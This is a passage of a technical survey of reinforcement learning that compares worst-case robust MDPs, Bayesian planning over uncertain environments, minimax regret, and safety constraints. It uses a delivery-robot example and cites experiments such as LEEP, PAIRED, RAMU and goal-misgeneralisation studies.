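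Learning during deployment is harder to accommodate. Suppose the robot makes many trips at one unknown site. It could try the short path a few times and keep using it if it rarely fell. But at a wet site each trial lowers the expected return by 1, while the long path always returns 8. A robot that maximises its worst-case return therefore never tries the short path, however long the deployment, and never finds out if the site is dry.

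A worst-case (max–min) objective can reward an agent for learning from what it sees, though. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two states in which the probability of moving to the first state is unknown but fixed, and each action is in effect a bet on which state comes next. The best policy that ignores the past has a worst-case return of $-\tfrac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$. A better policy plays the same way for two steps and then always bets on whichever state came up after the first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the worst-case return from about $-3.33$ to about $-2.66$.

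On this evidence, defenders can argue that rectangularity is at fault. If the adversary may choose the worst case separately in each state, the agent can't use what it observes in one state to learn about another, and for convex, closed and bounded uncertainty sets, some policy that ignores the past is as good as any. If the same unknown fact governs every state, learning can help. For the robot, defenders would also replace the set of sites with a set of distributions over sites, so that the adversary can't make every site wet and a few trials of the short path may be worthwhile. Both changes give up the assumptions that make robust MDPs solvable. In the family of uncertainty sets that includes the two-state example, with rewards that depend on the next state, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy is NP-hard.

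## The view that all three are planning under uncertainty about the environment

A robot that maximises its worst-case return never tries the short path, so it never finds out whether the site is dry. In the Bayesian view, the robot has a probability for each possible environment, as well as the set of environments. It starts with a prior, its probabilities before it sees any evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior as evidence comes in. Suppose the three kinds of site are equally likely and the robot falls on its first trip along the short path. The probability that the site is wet rises from 33% to 71%, the expected return of the short path drops from 8.6 to about 7.6, and the robot should switch to the long path.

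On this view, generalisation is the basic problem, because an agent in a new environment has to act without knowing how that environment behaves. Robustness is aversion to the risk this uncertainty creates, and safety is a limit on harm that must hold despite the uncertainty.

### How limited training hides the environment

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this kind of uncertainty matters even when the agent can see everything. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so ordinary RL teaches it to rely on maps. A new zoo's map also shows where the otters are, but if the robot misreads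 more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to peek.

The general argument starts from the fact that a limited set of training environments is consistent with many hypotheses about the rest. Each hypothesis is a complete MDP, which we can call $M$. During a test episode one hypothesis is true, it stays true until the episode ends, and the agent doesn't know which one it is. A decision problem with a hidden fact of this kind is a partially observed MDP (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP, because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and not from chance. If $D$ is the training data, a policy's score in the epistemic POMDP is

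$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M\mid D)}\big[J(\pi,M)\big].$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this score equals the expected return at test time, provided that the true environment is drawn from the prior. The proof follows directly from the definitions. The interesting consequences follow from known results about POMDPs. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, whereas in a POMDP the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomise.

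Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the failure by turning image classification into a game. The agent guesses which of ten labels fits a picture of an item of clothing. Each wrong guess earns a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 times. An agent trained on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm learned to give each picture one fixed label. When it misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label until it had no guesses left. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other ruled out labels that had already failed.

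For example, suppose a new picture has two plausible labels, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A policy that always guesses the likelier label has an average penalty of 4. The best policy without memory chooses labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, so it guesses the likelier label twice as often as the other, and its average penalty is 0.8. A policy that remembers which labels have failed and rules them out has an average penalty of 0.2.

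### What ensembles have achieved

Nobody can compute a posterior over whole video games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with a method called LEEP. They drew four overlapping samples from the 200 training levels of a Procgen game and trained one policy on each. A combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training penalises each policy for departing from the combined one. The combined policy is random only where the four disagree, whereas an entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies that randomise everywhere can do almost as badly as acting at random.

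In tests on four games with large generalisation gaps, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO scored below an untrained random policy, but LEEP did not.

Later results are less favourable to LEEP, but they support the idea behind it in some games. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran it on all 16 Procgen games and compared it with their own method, ExpGen. ExpGen trains ten policies for reward and one more to visit as many different states as possible. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a few steps. These are some of the average scores on new levels:

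| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

LEEP beat PPO in only three of the 16 games. Much of the shortfall arose in training. On StarPilot's training levels, for example, LEEP scored 5.3 and PPO scored 29.0. LEEP divides its training experience among four policies, while PPO uses the same amount to train one, so each of LEEP's policies may have learned too little. ExpGen did much better in Maze and Heist, where the agent must navigate an unfamiliar layout. In several other games, methods that teach the agent to ignore irrelevant visual detail did better than ExpGen with PPO. Uncertainty about the environment therefore explains part of the generalisation problem in Procgen, but probably not all of it.

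Memory alone doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can learn to tell its training environments apart without learning anything useful about others. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it couldn't see the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of the training mazes, presumably by working out which one it was in, but did no better than a random policy in new mazes.

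Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, applied the Bayesian idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Their method treats candidate answers as hypotheses and lowers the weight of those whose predicted rewards don't match the observed rewards. It outperformed GRPO, a common algorithm for training such models, and used up to 50% fewer tokens. They also proved that an adaptive policy can obtain exponentially more reward than a fixed one. With four equally likely answers, for example, a fixed policy finds the right one a quarter of the time, while an adaptive policy can try each in turn. The adaptive policy in the proof receives a reward after each attempt, but a real test question provides none, so the model has to infer whether an attempt has failed.

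Researchers still disagree about whether adapting during an episode counts as generalisation. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the goal as a single policy that depends only on the current state and works well in every environment. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the agent infers a hidden context, such as gravity or friction, from its own history.

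### Paying for information

The delivery robot example shows what we lose by using the narrower definition. When using the floor sensor carried no penalty, the robot earned an average reward of about 8.9. Suppose instead that testing the floor reduces the reward by 0.2 per trip.

| | Dry site | Damp site | Wet site | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short path | 9.8 | 9 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Always the long path | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
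| Test, then the better path | 9.6 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 8.73 |

Testing has the highest average return and reduces the average rate of falls from 14% to 4%. It would remain the best choice as long as the test lowered the return by less than about 0.33. But an operator who knew the site would skip the test and avoid losing 0.2, so testing isn't optimal at any single site. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty can consist of actions that are optimal in none of the possible environments. An algorithm that learns the best policy for each site and then combines them would therefore never learn to test the floor.

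A robot that maximises its worst-case return over sites also skips the test, because the worst case is the wet site, where testing earns 7.8 and the long path earns 8.

### Robustness as aversion to risk

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, contrasts worst-case methods with risk-sensitive ones, which account for how likely each outcome is. A Bayesian can therefore choose how cautious to be by applying a risk measure to the posterior, such as CVaR, which averages over a chosen percentage of the worst cases. With CVaR over the three sites, the robot should test the floor if the operator sets that percentage to at least 42%, and otherwise take the long path without testing.

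The standard way to plan with a changing posterior, described in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025), is to add the agent's belief about the context to the state, which turns the POMDP into a fully observed MDP. When the transition function is unknown, the result is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The value of an action in this model includes the value of what the agent will learn from it, so the floor test needs no exploration bonus.

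Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, optimise the CVaR of the total return in this enlarged problem. They extend the equivalence that Chow and colleagues found between CVaR and an adversary with a budget, who may now alter the prior as well as the transitions. If the adversary multiplies the prior probability of a transition function by $\delta$ and the transition probabilities along a path by $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_H$, its budget for the worst fraction $\lambda$ of cases is

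$$\delta\,\xi_1\,\xi_2\cdots\xi_H\le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The adversary can use its budget to make wet sites more likely, to make falls more likely at each site, or both.

One experiment was a betting game in which the player starts with 10 and may bet in six rounds. The probability of winning is the same in every round, but the player doesn't know it. Under the prior, it averages 10/11 and is usually close to either 0 or 1. If the player treated it as exactly 10/11, six losses in a row would have a probability of about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, the probability is about 1.9%, because if the chance of winning is low, it is low in every round. A risk-averse planner that used the average probability underestimated this risk, and its average result over the worst 3% of games was 0.

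Planners that kept track of the posterior gave these results:

| What the planner optimised | Average | Worst 20% of games | Worst 3% of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The most cautious planner in effect kept its stake and gave up an average gain of about 49. In a simulated driving task, the same degree of caution lowered the average return from 50.2 to 29.6 but raised the average over the worst 3% of journeys from 5.6 to 23.5. An agent's caution therefore comes from the risk measure someone chooses, not from being Bayesian, and that choice can greatly reduce the average return.

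### Safety as a limit

Adding a limit on harm completes the proposal. If $\rho$ is a risk measure for returns and $\rho_C$ one for costs, both taken over the posterior, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \rho\big[J(\pi,M)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_C\big[J_C(\pi,M)\big]\le\kappa,$$

where $\pi$ may use everything the agent has seen so far. The formula has room for all three goals.

In deep RL, the method closest to this view is RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), which Queeney and Benosman (2023) introduced in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. RAMU applies a risk measure over transition models to both the return and the cost. It collects data in a single training environment. For each observed transition, it generates five imaginary ones by stretching or shrinking the change in state by up to 20% in each dimension. It then estimates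 the future return and cost after each, and gives more weight to the worse estimates. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem with a worst case in both the objective and the cost limit, although the algorithm never has to search for an adversary.

They tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a walker and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each episode had 1,000 steps. A step could incur a cost of 1, and the episode's total cost had to stay within 100. They then evaluated the trained policies in altered versions of each environment. Rewards and costs below are relative to standard safe RL.

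| Method | Cases within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe RL | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training on varied simulators, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Training on varied simulators, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

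Considering a range of models raised the share of cases within the limit by 23 percentage points, and risk aversion added another 6. One case in five still broke the limit, because the guarantee covers only the distribution of models that the user chose.

RAMU is also less Bayesian than its distribution over models suggests. Queeney and Benosman distinguish their uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, and they set the distribution in advance instead of using a posterior that data can narrow. The distribution is also rectangular, and the policy has no memory. An agent trained with RAMU would therefore have no reason to run the floor test. RAMU combines robustness and safety but leaves out the learning that makes the Bayesian view attractive.

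### On average or at every site?

The floor test keeps the robot within the 5% limit only on average. The operator has to decide whether the limit applies to the average or to each site, and the decision changes the best policy:

| Policy | Average return | Average falls | Falls at the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, short path on 36% of trips | 8.21 | 5% | 10.7% |
| No test, short path on one trip in six | 8.10 | 2.3% | 5% |
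| Test, then the better path | 8.73 | 4% | 10% |
| Test, but toss a coin at damp sites | 8.57 | 2.3% | 5% |

If the limit on falls applies to the average across sites, the third policy is best. If it applies at every site, the fourth is best and costs 0.17 more per trip than the third. A risk-averse limit lies between these two and applies to the average over the worst sites. The third policy meets it if that average covers at least the worst 80% of sites, and fails otherwise.

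An average is a reasonable measure when the sites are possibilities for one place, because 4% is then the operator's probability of a fall before the test. The average is harder to defend when the sites are different places, because people at damp sites bear a 10% risk and gain nothing from the safety of people elsewhere. Even with a single place, once the operator learns from the test that the site is damp, sending the robot along the short path means knowingly accepting twice the limit.

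The operator could instead apply the limit to whatever the robot currently believes, but the robot can then earn more by not learning which kind of site it is at. Suppose it works only at dry and damp sites, in equal numbers. Without a test, it can take the short path on five trips in six and earn 9.17, with average falls of exactly 5%. With a free test, it must toss a coin to choose its path at every damp site, and it earns 9.15. A limit that applies at every site from the start avoids this problem, because knowing the site then never makes the limit stricter. The every-site limit therefore seems the better default for harm to bystanders, although it removes the probabilities of the different sites from the safety half of the problem.

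### Objections

Critics of the Bayesian view often start by objecting that the theorem about test returns assumes a correct prior, which nobody can check for environments that nobody has seen. Defenders can reply that a rough prior is often enough. For example, if dry and damp sites are equally likely and there is no limit on falls, testing is the best choice for any probability of a wet site between 20% and 86%. They can also point out that worst-case methods need someone to choose an uncertainty set, which is no easier to justify than a prior. But if the prior gives wet sites a probability of zero, neither evidence nor a risk measure can raise it.

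A more practical obstacle is that exact Bayesian planning is intractable in all but the simplest problems, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. In the six-round betting game, a near-exact method took 8,620 seconds, and Rigter and colleagues couldn't run it on the driving task. Their own method simulates a sample of possible futures and took between 18 and 79 seconds per game, but it can't handle complex priors. The worst-case view faces a similar difficulty when one unknown fact governs a whole episode. Approximations that need less computation exist, but they lose some of the theoretical benefits. ExpGen explores whenever its policies disagree, without accounting for the downsides of exploring, and Zisselman and colleagues warn that a wrong action can be disastrous in some settings.

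Rare disasters are the hardest case. Suppose that at one site in a thousand the short path leads into a stairwell. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average rate of falls and barely changes the average return. Defenders can correctly reply that the operator should set the penalty for the disaster to match its harm. An action that earns 1 at each of the other 999 sites is then worth avoiding if it loses more than 999 at this one. But the decision now depends on the product of a tiny probability and a huge loss, and training data provide little evidence about either. CVaR over the worst 3% of sites helps only partly, since it can raise the stairwell's probability to at most about 3%. A limit that applies at every site rules out relying on the short path if the robot can't detect the stairwell, whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

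## The view that regret is the right common measure

Worst-case return keeps the robot on the long path however rare wet sites are, and the Bayesian view needs a probability for every kind of site. Minimax regret needs no probabilities and is usually less cautious. It scores a policy by its regret, the shortfall against the best policy for the environment it turns out to be in:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',P)-J(\pi,P).$$

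A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over the uncertainty set as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,P).$$

The best returns at the dry, damp and wet sites are 9.8, 9 and 8, so the robot's options compare as follows:

| Regret | Dry site | Damp site | Wet site | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short path | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the long path | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
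| Short path on 64% of trips | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Test the floor, then the better path | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the robot must commit to one path, the short one minimises its largest regret. Randomising lowers the largest regret, and testing the floor lowers that regret further, even though the test reduces the return by 0.2. A robot that maximises worst-case return would not test the floor, but one that uses minimax regret would, as long as testing lowers the return by less than 0.64. An agent can therefore have a reason to gather information without having a prior.

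The statistician L. J. Savage suggested the minimax regret criterion but did not endorse it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). It is appealing as a common measure because one number, the largest regret over the uncertainty set, bears on both robustness and generalisation. If the test environments come from that set, in any proportions, the average return is below the best achievable by at most the largest regret.

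Advocates of regret object to worst-case return mainly because it can't distinguish good policies from bad ones when the uncertainty set includes an impossible environment. Suppose the set also includes a flooded site where every path returns 0. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0. Regret at the flooded site is 0 for every policy, so adding the site doesn't change any policy's worst-case regret.

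The difference between regret and return matters most when an adversary chooses the training environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated one-legged hopper while an adversary applied forces to its joints. When they removed the cap on those forces, an adversary that minimised return drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, while one that maximised regret kept the task feasible.

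### Choosing training environments by regret

In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses those features during training. Dennis and colleagues introduced the approach with a method called PAIRED, which trains three programs together: a designer, a protagonist (the agent the developer wants to train) and an antagonist (a second agent). Each round of training has four steps.

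1. The designer builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The designer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three update their policies.

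The designer gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents score zero. If faster solutions score higher, the designer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to build harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. These figures come from ten attempts by each of five trained agents, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

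In theory, PAIRED gives the protagonist a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium and the designer and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents at once may never converge to such an equilibrium.

They also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that every return counts as either a success or a failure, that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread within each, and that some single policy succeeds wherever any policy can. In the delivery robot example, the long path succeeds at every site, yet minimax regret prefers the short path, which fails on 30% of trips at the wet site. The theorem doesn't apply because the short path's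 expected return there, 7, is an average over successes and failures, which violates the first condition. When outcomes depend on chance, a substantial risk of failure can produce only a small regret.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Without a floor test, the robot can't get its largest regret below 0.64, because it is compared with a policy that knows the site and it doesn't know the site itself. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that such irreducible regret can stop learning. In their example, some mazes end in a junction where one arm earns 1 and the other −1, and the agent can't see which is which. Guessing has an expected return of 0, so its regret is 1, and no policy can guarantee less. In ordinary mazes the regret is never more than 0.9. A designer that maximises regret therefore keeps presenting the junction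 mazes, where the agent can learn nothing more, and the agent gets almost no practice in ordinary ones.

Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret but add a way to choose among the policies that achieve it. Their method first finds a minimax-regret policy and fixes its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the designer has used. It then sets those environments aside, minimises the largest regret over the rest, and repeats. They prove that the original bound still holds and that the largest regret on the remaining environments never rises.

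One test of the refined method was a game with 64 levers, of which one earns 1 and the others −1. The agent can see which lever is correct in some rounds but not in others, and rewards are ten times larger in the hidden rounds. Guessing in the hidden rounds has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible play in the visible rounds has a regret of 2. A policy that guesses in the hidden rounds and always pulls a wrong lever in the visible ones is therefore a minimax-regret policy. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden rounds and failed the visible ones, while the refined method solved every visible round.

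The refined method requires knowing which situations could have arisen in the environments already set aside, and this may be impractical outside small problems. Beukman and colleagues also designed their tests to contain irreducible regret, which they note has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

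Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

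Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere. But a developer who hasn't noticed the ambiguity won't know which feature to vary.

Regret offers a way to find these levels automatically. An agent that always goes right has no regret when the coin is at the end, but if it misses a coin elsewhere, its regret is close to 10. A designer that maximises regret should therefore keep moving the coin until the agent learns to follow it.

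In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into two theorems and an experiment. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that ignores the right goal then loses at most 0.01 of average return in training. They prove that if training stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in every new level. They also prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable loses at most 0.01 of average return under any mix of levels.

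The second theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, so that a single policy can have zero regret everywhere. If no such policy exists, the bound grows by the irreducible regret. The new levels must also be among those the designer can create, and the reward must be correct in them. If the reward is wrong in these rare cases, training on them would teach the wrong goal more effectively.

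The experiment used three kinds of maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for opening chests with keys. Levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting them.

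Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared training on randomly drawn levels with two methods that favour levels of high estimated regret. Robust PLR stores and replays such levels, and ACCEL also makes small edits to them. Each method used one of two regret estimates, either the best return ever achieved on the level minus the current average, or an exact figure from a program that solves the maze.

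Random sampling needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to teach the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three kinds of maze at every share above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

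The other combinations each failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Replay can't repeat a level that has never come up, and when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%, ACCEL worked only if its edits could create them. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than random sampling. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the mouse seldom earned a high return there by chance. The estimate therefore understated the best possible return, and ACCEL moved training away from those levels. The study provides good evidence for minimax regret as an objective, but its strongest results depended on a maze solver, and most real tasks have no equivalent.

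### Estimating regret without the best policy

Exact regret requires the best policy for each environment, and a developer with those policies would have little need for training. PAIRED uses the antagonist in place of the best policy, but a lucky trip can inflate its regret estimate. Suppose both agents take the short path ten times at the wet site. The antagonist's best trip almost certainly earns 10 and the protagonist's average is about 7, so the estimated regret is 3 although the true regret is 1. The estimate also rewards the antagonist for staying on the short path, because the long path never earns more than 8.

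Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that common regret estimates also miss the hardest levels. One estimate gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than it expected, which seldom happens on hard levels. Another needs at least one successful attempt. Their own estimate measures how far the agent's forecast of its total return falls during an attempt, by subtracting later forecasts from the highest one. If the forecasts are accurate and the environment has no randomness, the best policy could at least match the highest forecast.

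Mead and colleagues report that their estimate outperformed earlier ones, especially when the designer built the level while the agent explored it. But too high a forecast can make an unsolvable level look valuable, so they score any level the agent has never solved as zero. This rule also excludes solvable levels the agent hasn't solved yet, which may include the ones it most needs to train on.

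Some researchers choose levels by learnability instead of regret, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent solves the level. It is easier to measure than regret, but it doesn't solve the problem of irreducible regret. An agent that guesses at an unmarked junction succeeds half the time, so the level gets the highest possible score even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

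The problem remains hard even when every environment is known exactly. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-hard to find the deterministic, memoryless policy that minimises the largest regret over a finite set of MDPs. They also consider operators who learn which environment they face just before deployment and can choose from a few prepared policies. In their tests, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. The delivery robot needs exactly two policies, one for each path.

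### Regret and the limit on harm

The regret in the robot's table counts only lost reward. By this measure, taking the long path at a dry site (a regret of 1.8) is worse than taking the short path at a wet site (a regret of 1), although the first harms nobody and the second leads to a fall on 30% of trips.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to regret on similar grounds. A policy can fall well short of the best one and still be useful, so distance from the best can't separate disappointing results from catastrophic ones. They propose two reference points that regret doesn't contain: the value if no agent is deployed, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their grid example these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores 7 has done harm, and one that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained.

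The natural repair is to compare the robot with the best safe policy for each site. This fixes one fault, which is that a forbidden route can change the choice between two permitted ones. Suppose that at wet sites a staff corridor offers a return of 9.5, but the operator forbids robots to use it. If the comparison policy may use the corridor, regret at the wet site rises to 2.5 for the short path and 1.5 for the long path. The long path then has the smaller maximum regret, so the choice switches from the short path to the long one.

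It doesn't enforce the limit, however. With at most 5% falls allowed at each site, the best safe returns are 9.8, 8.5 and 8:

| Regret against the best safe policy | Dry site | Damp site | Wet site | Falls at the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short path | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 30% |
| Short path on 64% of trips | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Short path on one trip in six | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5% |
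| Test, then the best safe policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% |

At the damp site, a robot that breaks the limit has negative regret, so it looks better than the best safe policy. Without a test, the policy with the smallest maximum regret still falls on 19% of trips at the wet site. The operator has to impose the limit on the robot as well as on the comparison policy. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) does this for agents that must keep a promise with a given probability. Regret against the best safe policy is therefore a sensible measure of performance within a limit, but the limit remains a separate constraint.

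There may be no best safe policy if the comparison covers many situations at once. *Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (2022) compares controllers with one that knows all future disturbances, and points out that there may be no single safe controller that is best against every disturbance. Choosing the comparison policy separately for each environment avoids this problem.

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) uses regret to evaluate agents that learn during deployment. The agent must be safe in every environment that was plausible at the start, and its regret is measured against a safe policy chosen with knowledge of the true environment. This measure can reveal a failure to learn that worst-case return misses. An agent that never learns can have the best possible worst-case return, but its regret grows with every step if the environment is better than the worst case.

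Some of this regret may be unavoidable. In one of Saligrama's examples, a machine earns more at higher power, but if it is worn, power uses up a fixed safety margin. Running the machine also provides evidence about wear, but the agent can gather only a limited amount before exceeding a worn machine's margin. That limit is fixed, while the evidence needed for a safe decision grows with the length of the deployment. Suppose the limit is 1 nat, a unit of information, and the machine runs for 1,000 rounds with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a violation. By Saligrama's bound, the agent then needs at least about 13 nats to close the gap to the informed policy. With only 1 nat, it loses at least roughly 18% of that gap if the machine is healthy.

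The robot has the same problem if the operator limits total falls instead of falls per trip. Suppose the operator allows an expected 1.5 falls over the whole deployment. Five short trips at a wet site would use up that allowance. The robot would complete five short trips without a fall at 90% of dry sites but also at 17% of wet ones, so five such trips would not prove that the floor is dry. A limit of 5% per trip makes learning easier, because the robot can keep taking the short path on one trip in six and collect evidence for as long as it works there. Saligrama proves that an agent's average regret per step can shrink towards zero when it can repeat a safe and informative experiment in this way and return to a safe position after each one.

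## The view that the models should be joined, not reduced to one

Even with regret as the measure, the robot needed a separate limit to stay safe. Some researchers see no reason to remove such a limit. They keep reward, harm and uncertainty as distinct parts of one larger problem, so that each can have its own test.

### Two worst cases

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, proposed merging the robust MDP with the constrained MDP. They argued that robustness matters at least as much for the limit as for the return, because an operator wants to know before deployment that harm will stay within its limit. The result is the robust constrained MDP:

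$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi,P)\le\kappa.$$

The formula searches the uncertainty set twice, once for the lowest return and once for the greatest harm. So far the wet site has been the worst for both, so both searches have picked it. Suppose instead that the operator can rule out wet sites, but some floors are sticky. On a sticky floor the robot never falls, but it arrives late and the short path has a return of only 8.5.

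| | Dry site | Damp site | Sticky site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path: expected return | 9.8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Short path: chance of a fall | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Best return within a 5% limit, if the operator knows the site | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The damp site now limits the robot to taking the short path half the time, and the sticky site sets its worst-case earnings at 8.25. If the operator knew the site, the robot could earn at least 8.5 wherever it was. The policy therefore has to meet a standard that no single site sets. The lower figure is accurate, because a robot that doesn't know the site will earn 8.25 if the floor turns out to be sticky.

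The two searches can also leave no acceptable policy. Suppose one of two paths is icy, with a 30% chance of a fall, but the operator doesn't know which. Each possible site has a safe path, but however the robot divides its trips between the two paths, it falls on at least 15% of them at one of the possible sites. It therefore can't meet a 5% limit without a test to find out which path is icy.

### From the formula to algorithms

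Russel and colleagues build the uncertainty set from data. For each state and action, it contains every distribution over next states within a certain distance of the estimated one. That distance shrinks with the number $n$ of observations:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the set misses the truth. If the robot falls twice in 100 trips, and we count three states and two actions with $\delta=0.05$, the set includes fall rates up to about 20%.

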